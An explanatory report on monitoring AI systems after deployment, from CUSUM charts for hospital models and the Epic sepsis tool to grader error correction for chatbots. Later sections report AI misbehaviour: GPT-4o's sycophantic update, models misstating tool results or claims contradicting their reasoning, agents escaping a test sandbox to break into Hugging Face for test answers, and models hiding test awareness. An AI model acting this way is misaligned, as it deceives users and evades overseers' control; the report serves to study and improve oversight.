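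The hospital with the scan-triage tool could chart missed bleeds. It sees about 50 confirmed bleeds a month, so at a sensitivity of 95% the tool should miss an average of 2.5. A simple chart might raise an alarm when one month's count is more than three standard deviations above that average, which here means eight or more misses. If sensitivity fell to 90%, the average would rise to five misses a month, but only about one month in eight would have eight or more, so the decline could continue for most of a year before anyone noticed.

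A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. Each month the hospital takes the number of misses, subtracts the expected 2.5 and a further allowance of 1 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With five misses every month, the total goes from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5. If the hospital's limit is 4, the alarm comes in the third month.

A limit of 7 would delay the alarm to the fifth month, and each month of delay means two or three more missed bleeds. But a limit of 4 causes more false alarms, because two unlucky months with six misses each would cross it even if nothing was wrong with the tool. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The choice of limit therefore depends on how harmful a missed bleed is compared with a wasted investigation, which the hospital must judge rather than a statistician.

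Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure, with charts for two inputs and for the relation between inputs and outcome. They set each chart's false alarm rate at 5% and introduced a change at the 30th patient. The alarm came at the 35th patient. Using more charts raises the chance of a false alarm, however. Three independent charts at 5% each would give at least one about 14% of the time. A hospital that charts hundreds of variables separately has to allow for this, or it will constantly be investigating false alarms.

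Patients also differ more than factory parts, so a risk-adjusted CUSUM compares results with those expected for the particular patients. This keeps a run of difficult cases from looking like a failure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. Sound and images have no obvious average to plot. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of COVID-19 audio recordings that instead measured the statistical distance between batches of data and ran a CUSUM on that distance.

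### When the inputs look normal and the model is wrong

If 2% of the lender's low-risk customers default, along with 5% of the medium-risk ones and 10% of the high-risk ones, the original shares of 50, 30 and 20% give an expected default rate of 4.5%. If interest rates then rise and customers in every band default twice as often, the overall rate rises to 9%. The PSI is exactly zero, because the applicants look the same as before. The scorecard also ranks customers as well as it used to, so a check of its ranking would not reveal the problem either. The scorecard has lost its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk.

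The PSI can also rise while the scorecard stays accurate. If the shares in the three bands move to 35, 30 and 35% but the default rate in each band stays the same, the PSI is 0.14, and the scorecard's predicted default rate for each band is still correct. The overall expected default rate rises to 5.7%, as the model would predict.

Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that scorecards for collecting debts may look stable while inflation or interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. They also note that shifts in two attributes can offset each other, so the average predicted risk hardly changes. Charts of which variables the model relies on do not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues explain that these charts usually reflect the existing model and its inputs, and that a variable can appear more important while becoming less predictive.

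Input checks are still worth running because they take little time or effort and would catch a new test kit or a broken data feed. They provide evidence that the model is receiving familiar data, but measuring its accuracy requires data on outcomes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore call for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance, and for methods that need few labelled cases.

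### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The hospital learns the correct answer for a head scan soon after the radiologist reads it. The lender has to wait 12 months to learn whether a customer defaults, and even then it may have too little evidence to judge its scorecard. If it approves 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it should expect five defaults, but it would see eight or more about 13% of the time even if the scorecard were perfectly accurate.

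Monitoring an earlier outcome can give a warning sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days, and a lender could similarly count first missed payments. However, the early outcome may stop tracking the one that matters.

Some predictions can't be checked because the outcome never happens. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have done the job, so neither can tell how many of its refusals were mistakes, though both can count their bad acceptances. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses in exchange for the information, but an employer would find this harder to justify.

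In medicine, acting on a prediction may change the outcome. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without help. A model flags 100 patients, including 50 of the 60. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of those 50 cases. Only 10 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, along with the 10 the model missed. Judged by these outcomes, the share of correct alerts, or positive predictive value, appears to be 10% when it was really 50%, and sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 83%. A hospital that relied on these figures might discard a model that had helped staff prevent 40 cases of deterioration.

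*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the relative error was about 40% in observed sensitivity and about 65% in observed positive predictive value, although the model had not changed.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on that group. That may be unethical once staff depend on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them to the number observed. In the example above, adding the 40 prevented cases to the 10 observed ones gives the correct figure of 50 in 100.

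The corrected estimates stayed close to the truth in the simulations. In a real hospital, though, the number of prevented cases is unknown. Estimating it requires a good account of how well the treatment works and why some patients receive it, and nobody can fully test whether that account leaves out anything important. The method is also limited to yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and models that influence staff only through alerts.

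### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of it. Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

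In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which is a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

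At the alert setting tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

These figures do not show that the model had drifted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores the model produced after clinicians had acted. A hospital that monitored the model only for change since installation could have found no change in a model that had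 performed poorly from the start.

Later studies of the first version were mostly unfavourable. Another Michigan team found that it did no better than chance on data recorded before patients received tests or treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients and obtained an AUC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

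Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time, the results were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

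The alerts were imprecise even though the AUC was good. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, which the model needs to give reliable scores.

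In the study by Wong and colleagues, alerts could also alter outcomes, but with the opposite effect. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can help create the case it predicted, which makes the model look better. The researchers thought this bias was limited because sepsis rates had not changed noticeably and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

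A silent test avoids the difficulty because clinicians don't see the model's scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one on the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, and reported it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. For the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. They calculated performance every week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. This evidence is useful, but it covers less than six months at one hospital group, before the alerts could influence anybody.

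A hospital that wants a measurable claim about this model therefore has to specify the definition of sepsis, the alert setting and the point at which it stops counting predictions, as well as the model version and the patients.

### Medical devices in use

Few medical AI products come with evidence of this kind. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals may hold unpublished results that this search would miss,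 but buyers cannot rely on those.

The FDA is still collecting ideas on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices. On 30 September 2025 it asked for public comment on practical ways to measure their performance in real use, including how to detect and handle changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes questions about metrics, time frames and the role of human expert review. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again asked about monitoring. The agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life in January 2025, and had not finalised it when it put the guidance on its priority list for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize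 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

Rules on updates are more developed. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the FDA required developers to leave an algorithm unchanged after approval. This protected patients from bad updates but let models' performance decline as hospitals changed. The agency had already proposed that developers submit a document describing in advance how they would create and validate changes. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA now calls them predetermined change control plans. A plan sets out the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

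For a sepsis model, a plan could allow yearly retraining on recent patients if the new version reaches a stated sensitivity on cases kept out of training. The threshold would then be on record before anyone sees the result, which NIST's framework does not require. But the plan covers only changes the developer makes. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts admitting sicker patients, the device's software stays the same, and only monitoring will show whether it still works.

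Who should do that monitoring is also unsettled. A developer can combine data from many hospitals but has an interest in good results. A hospital sees only its own cases, though it can choose the measures that matter to its patients. Feng and colleagues expect developers and hospitals to share the work, and want an independent body to carry out the monitoring that regulators rely on. They also found very few studies of whether continuous monitoring of medical AI works, and most of those used simulated data or a single private dataset.

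The FDA has since given the patient safety organisation ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable. He advised hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene when it fails. For the triage tool, that means naming someone who can switch it off on the night the chart crosses its limit, and someone who decides when it is safe to turn it back on.

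## Monitoring chatbots and agents in use

A chatbot produces paragraphs, and several different answers to one question may be acceptable. Often nobody records whether the answer it gave was right, whereas users of a sepsis model, which produces a score, usually learn later whether the patient had sepsis. An agent, which is a model that can operate other software, also takes actions, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking.

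Suppose a hospital group runs an online assistant that answers patients' questions and can book, move and cancel appointments. It handles a million conversations a year. The group worries most that the assistant will tell a patient to wait when they describe an emergency, or change the wrong person's appointment. Some patients will complain, but many failures will leave no trace outside the conversation. A person or program therefore has to read and judge the conversations, and the group's claims about the assistant can be no more accurate than those judgements.

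### Logs, traces and samples

The group first needs a log of each conversation that includes the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any documents the assistant looked up. For an agent, it also needs a trace of every call to another program, in order, with what the agent sent and what came back. A reviewer who sees only "Your appointment is booked" cannot tell whether the booking system accepted the request. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 claimed to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so in about 259 of every 100,000 turns.

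Many models also write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read this reasoning do better than monitors that see only the actions. But suppliers may withhold the raw reasoning, as OpenAI does, and the hospital group would then have to work from the trace.

Logs are of little use if no monitor checks them. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the affected evaluations, according to *Do AI models want to be monitored*.

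Reading a million conversations is too much work for people and may be too expensive even with a large model, so the monitoring team has to sample. A random sample shows how common a failure is, but it has to be large if the failure is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A targeted sample, such as all conversations that mention chest pain, turns up more failures for the same effort. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

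A targeted sample overstates how common failures are, but the group can correct for this if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. If it reads every conversation that mentions chest pain and one in 100 of the rest, each failure it finds among the rest counts as 100.

### Classifiers, model graders and people

A classifier is usually a small model trained to recognise one kind of content, and it costs little to run on every conversation. A model grader, or "LLM judge", is a large language model that receives a conversation and a written rubric and decides whether the assistant broke the rubric's rules. Human reviewers review the doubtful cases and check the grader's decisions.

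Model graders can be fairly accurate on a narrow question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model classified pairs of comments on a scientific paper as similar or not. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity).

Long conversations with an agent are harder to grade. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied test conversations, generated by a program, with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic quality check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check had flagged none.

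The main cause was how the company had set up the check. The judging model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The rubric had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the model marked 113 of the 114 cases as failures of brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use those scores. It responded only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The result of 0 out of 23 is therefore a poor measure of how well a language model can grade. It does give the hospital group a good reason to plant a known failure and see whether an alarm reaches anyone.

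Some of the defects were also hard to see in a single reply. In one scenario, a customer puts drinks in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader has to compare the allergy with the cart to see the danger, so it will miss the problem if it scores only the tone of the last message. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the grader the cart's contents before and after each turn, and adding headings for safety and for tracking the order. They have not tested either remedy.

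Human annotators also miss defects. Two of them independently read 80 of the coffee conversations and agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. A hospital group that measures its grader against a single human reader will therefore count some of the grader's correct flags as false alarms and overlook some of its misses.

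Graders and people can still do better together than either can alone. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent working alone exposed only one of three models that engaged in sabotage. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The scores were not conclusive, but they narrowed the auditor's search.

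### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the assistant fails in 0.1% of its million conversations, and the group's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be very good for open-ended text.

| | Real failures | Harmless conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **999,000** | **1,000,000** |

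Only about one flag in twelve marks a real failure, because harmless conversations outnumber failures 999 to 1. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 363 hours, or about nine working weeks, to check them all.

The group could send the flagged conversations to a second grader. If this grader were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first grader's, about 810 real failures and 100 false alarms would remain, but the second grader would miss another 90 failures. In practice, two similar models will probably misjudge the same conversations, so the second grader would remove fewer false alarms than this.

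The raw flagged rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true failure rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. Flags come from real failures that the detector catches and harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

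flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.1%, which is correct.

The correction works this well only because the example assumes that the group knows the specificity exactly. If the group uses 99% but the specificity is really 98.9%, the detector produces 10,989 false alarms and a flagged rate of 1.1889%. The formula then gives a failure rate of 0.21%, about double the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero.

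The group would need people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. The 94 dissimilar pairs in the study of scientific reviewers are consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

This matters much less for common failures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) checked add-on "skills" for AI agents for security vulnerabilities and flagged 26.1% of the skills. With a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, the corrected figure was 26.5%. It would be 26.4% if the specificity were 0.1 percentage points lower. For rare failures, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when only 0.1% of content breaks the rules, about half of all detections are false even if the grader wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless items.

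The hospital group can estimate its failure rate with less work by having people check a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 1,000, about 83 would be real failures. Applying that share to all 10,890 flags gives about 900 real failures, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives a total of about 1,000, including those the monitor missed. This estimate does not depend on the specificity.

It still depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the 100 missed failures are hidden among 989,110 unflagged conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 9,900 of those to find one. The group can plant known failures and count how many the detector flags, but that measures sensitivity only to the kinds of failure the group thought of.

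The formula cannot correct the estimate when a detector flags nothing, as in the batch of 100 coffee conversations, because it then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. For example, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 85%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

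According to the same work, reusing a grader's measured error rates for a new model assumes that those rates have not changed. A new version of the assistant may write more fluently, which could make its mistakes harder for the grader to spot. The group therefore has to measure the grader's error rates again after a major update, on conversations sampled in the same way as those it monitors.

### What users report, and what they use it for

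Complaints and ratings can reveal problems that nobody put in a rubric. But patients may rate an answer by how it made them feel, so a patient who is told that chest pain is nothing to worry about may well click the thumbs-up, even if the advice is wrong.

The group also needs to know what people use the assistant for, preferably without staff reading patients' conversations. Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (2024). A model, instructed to leave out personal details, first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards clusters with few conversations or users. Another model grades each remaining cluster's summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names. Clio also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy so that an analyst can move from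 broad topics to narrow ones.

A hospital group with such a tool might discover that thousands of patients ask its booking assistant about drug doses. It could then write a rubric for dosing advice and grade the answers, because the clusters would not show how often the advice was wrong. The tool also omits small clusters by design. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the analyst would never see a cluster of 40 in which every patient received the same dangerous answer.

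*Clio* names two remaining privacy risks. The safeguards could all fail on the same piece of personal information, or a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic says it regularly audits the protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since found that private information can still be extracted from the summaries.

### Escalation, updates and rollback

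The hospital group should decide in advance what action each flag leads to. A possible emergency should go to a nurse within minutes, while an awkward tone can wait for a weekly review. The group can also hold an agent's risky actions until a person approves them. Going back to an earlier model version stops further errors but does not restore appointments the agent has already cancelled, so staff need the trace to find and restore them.

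The supplier of the underlying model may also change it without the group's knowledge. The assistant's answers can then change from one day to the next, even though the group's own software and the name on the contract stay the same. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the group can stay on one until it has tested the next. Otherwise, the group has to detect changes itself.

A regression test can help detect changes in the model's behavior. The group agrees on what counts as an acceptable answer for each conversation in a set, runs the set every night and after every announced update, and compares the pass rates. Because the model's answers vary, the group has to run each conversation several times to distinguish a real change from chance. It also has to add new conversations, because the set covers only the problems and questions known when it was written.

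A staged release limits the damage from faults the tests miss. The group could give the new version to 1% of patients first, then 10%, then everyone. The first stage can reveal a gross fault, such as an assistant that cancels every appointment it handles, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones. A stage with 1,000 conversations would contain on average one failure at the old rate of 0.1% and two if the rate had doubled, which is too small a difference to detect.

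### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests in unusual detail. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also talked to it before launch, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

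OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its required pre-release checks did not include a test for it, and it had not told its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also added those ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. A model that flatters people will tend to do well on a test of whether people like it. Each of the update's changes had also looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but it suspects that they caused the problem in combination.

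OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI was monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

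Monitoring after release detected the fault within three days, but by then all users had the update. OpenAI did not know how many conversations had gone wrong because it had no measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. In future, it said, it would announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. That promise may be the most useful one for a business that depends on someone else's model, although the business still has to run its own regression tests in case an announcement leaves something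 out.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a test that uses real conversations in place of prepared questions. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, automatically removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then count the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, to forecast how common each will be in use. After release, the company runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

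In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns. The forecast comes from a version of the test that the researchers improved after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
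|---|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

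The test predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly, which would have been a valuable warning, but its estimate for the calculator trick was off by a factor of 21. Across all 20 behaviours, it was no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. It did better where behaviour changed a lot. Among 13 types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between successive models, it predicted the direction of change correctly for 12, while OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts did so for seven.

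The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. The method does not cover behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for those. The 20 categories include emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions, but not sycophancy itself.

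Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model could damage live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The imitation was poor at first. OpenAI then also gave the imitating model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. With that access, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

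The hospital group could use a simple version of this method before it accepts a new model. It would replay last month's conversations against a copy of the booking system and have people check a sample of the grader's flags.

### What the published rates support

Few companies publish anything like OpenAI's figures for misbehaviour in real use. These figures specify the property, the measure and many of the conditions. The GPT-5.4 figures come from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. They exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also exclude use through OpenAI's programming interface, so they are not evidence about an assistant that a hospital runs through that interface.

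The paper sets no maximum acceptable rate for any of the behaviours. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, does the grading, and the researchers say that the measurements "have been validated but may be imperfect". They report no sensitivity or specificity, so a reader cannot apply the correction. Since the self-harm grader flags only 3.7 turns in 100,000, it must leave at least 99.996% of harmless turns unflagged, but it could be missing most of the real cases without the published rate showing it.

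The figures may also go out of date quickly. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, possibly because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings. A rate measured in March is therefore weak evidence about the rate in May, even if the model's name is the same.

Outsiders can check little of this. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about leading models often comes from conversations that only the developer can see. OpenAI also tried the replay method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a chatbot, but WildChat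 has no comparable record of agents at work.

Several of OpenAI's categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. A grader can tell that a model's claim contradicts its reasoning only if the written reasoning mentions the point. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this evidence may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

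Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not say so. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

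Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning has made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity. The hospital group could not run such a monitor on a supplier's closed model, because it would need access to the model's internal activity. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

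## Reporting incidents and learning from them

Monitoring sometimes reveals an incident, an event in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to it. The organisation then has to judge how serious the event was, tell the people and authorities concerned, find and correct the cause, and check that the correction worked. Most organisations do this privately, but OpenAI published a long account of the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running during that incident.

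OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems and had left out some of its products' safeguards. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. An incident in a deployed system goes through the same stages, though no deployed product failed here.

### From the first sign to a tested correction

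Detecting incidents requires a log that records each action and its time, and a person or program that reads the log promptly. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and about seven weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests on 20 July.

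Triage is deciding what an alert means and whether to stop the system. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some in May. Staff doing triage therefore need to find earlier alerts about the same system and a note of who dismissed each one and why. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

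To rate an incident's severity, responders have to know what the system reached, who was affected and whether the effects can be undone. OpenAI's logs could show what its agents sent, but Hugging Face needed its own logs to establish what happened on its servers. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A first rating may be too low. OpenAI's 21 July notice (OpenAI, 2026) named only one outside company as a victim, Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

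OpenAI notified Hugging Face and published its notice within about two days of the July alert. A useful notice includes the time of the event, the system version, and the records or people affected, all of which have to come from the logs.

Investigators need more than the log of an incident to find its root causes. Software flaws let the agents out, but OpenAI also examined training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible for the models. They had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI names the missing monitors and poor escalation as further causes.

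A first explanation can also be wrong. Anthropic reported similar incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. Its investigators had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from several points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. The investigators concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no single cause in its training. An organisation can run this kind of experiment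 only if it has kept the full transcript and the exact version of the model.

One of OpenAI's corrections sets a time limit that an auditor could check. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The log has to record when the alert reached them, what they decided and when the activity stopped.

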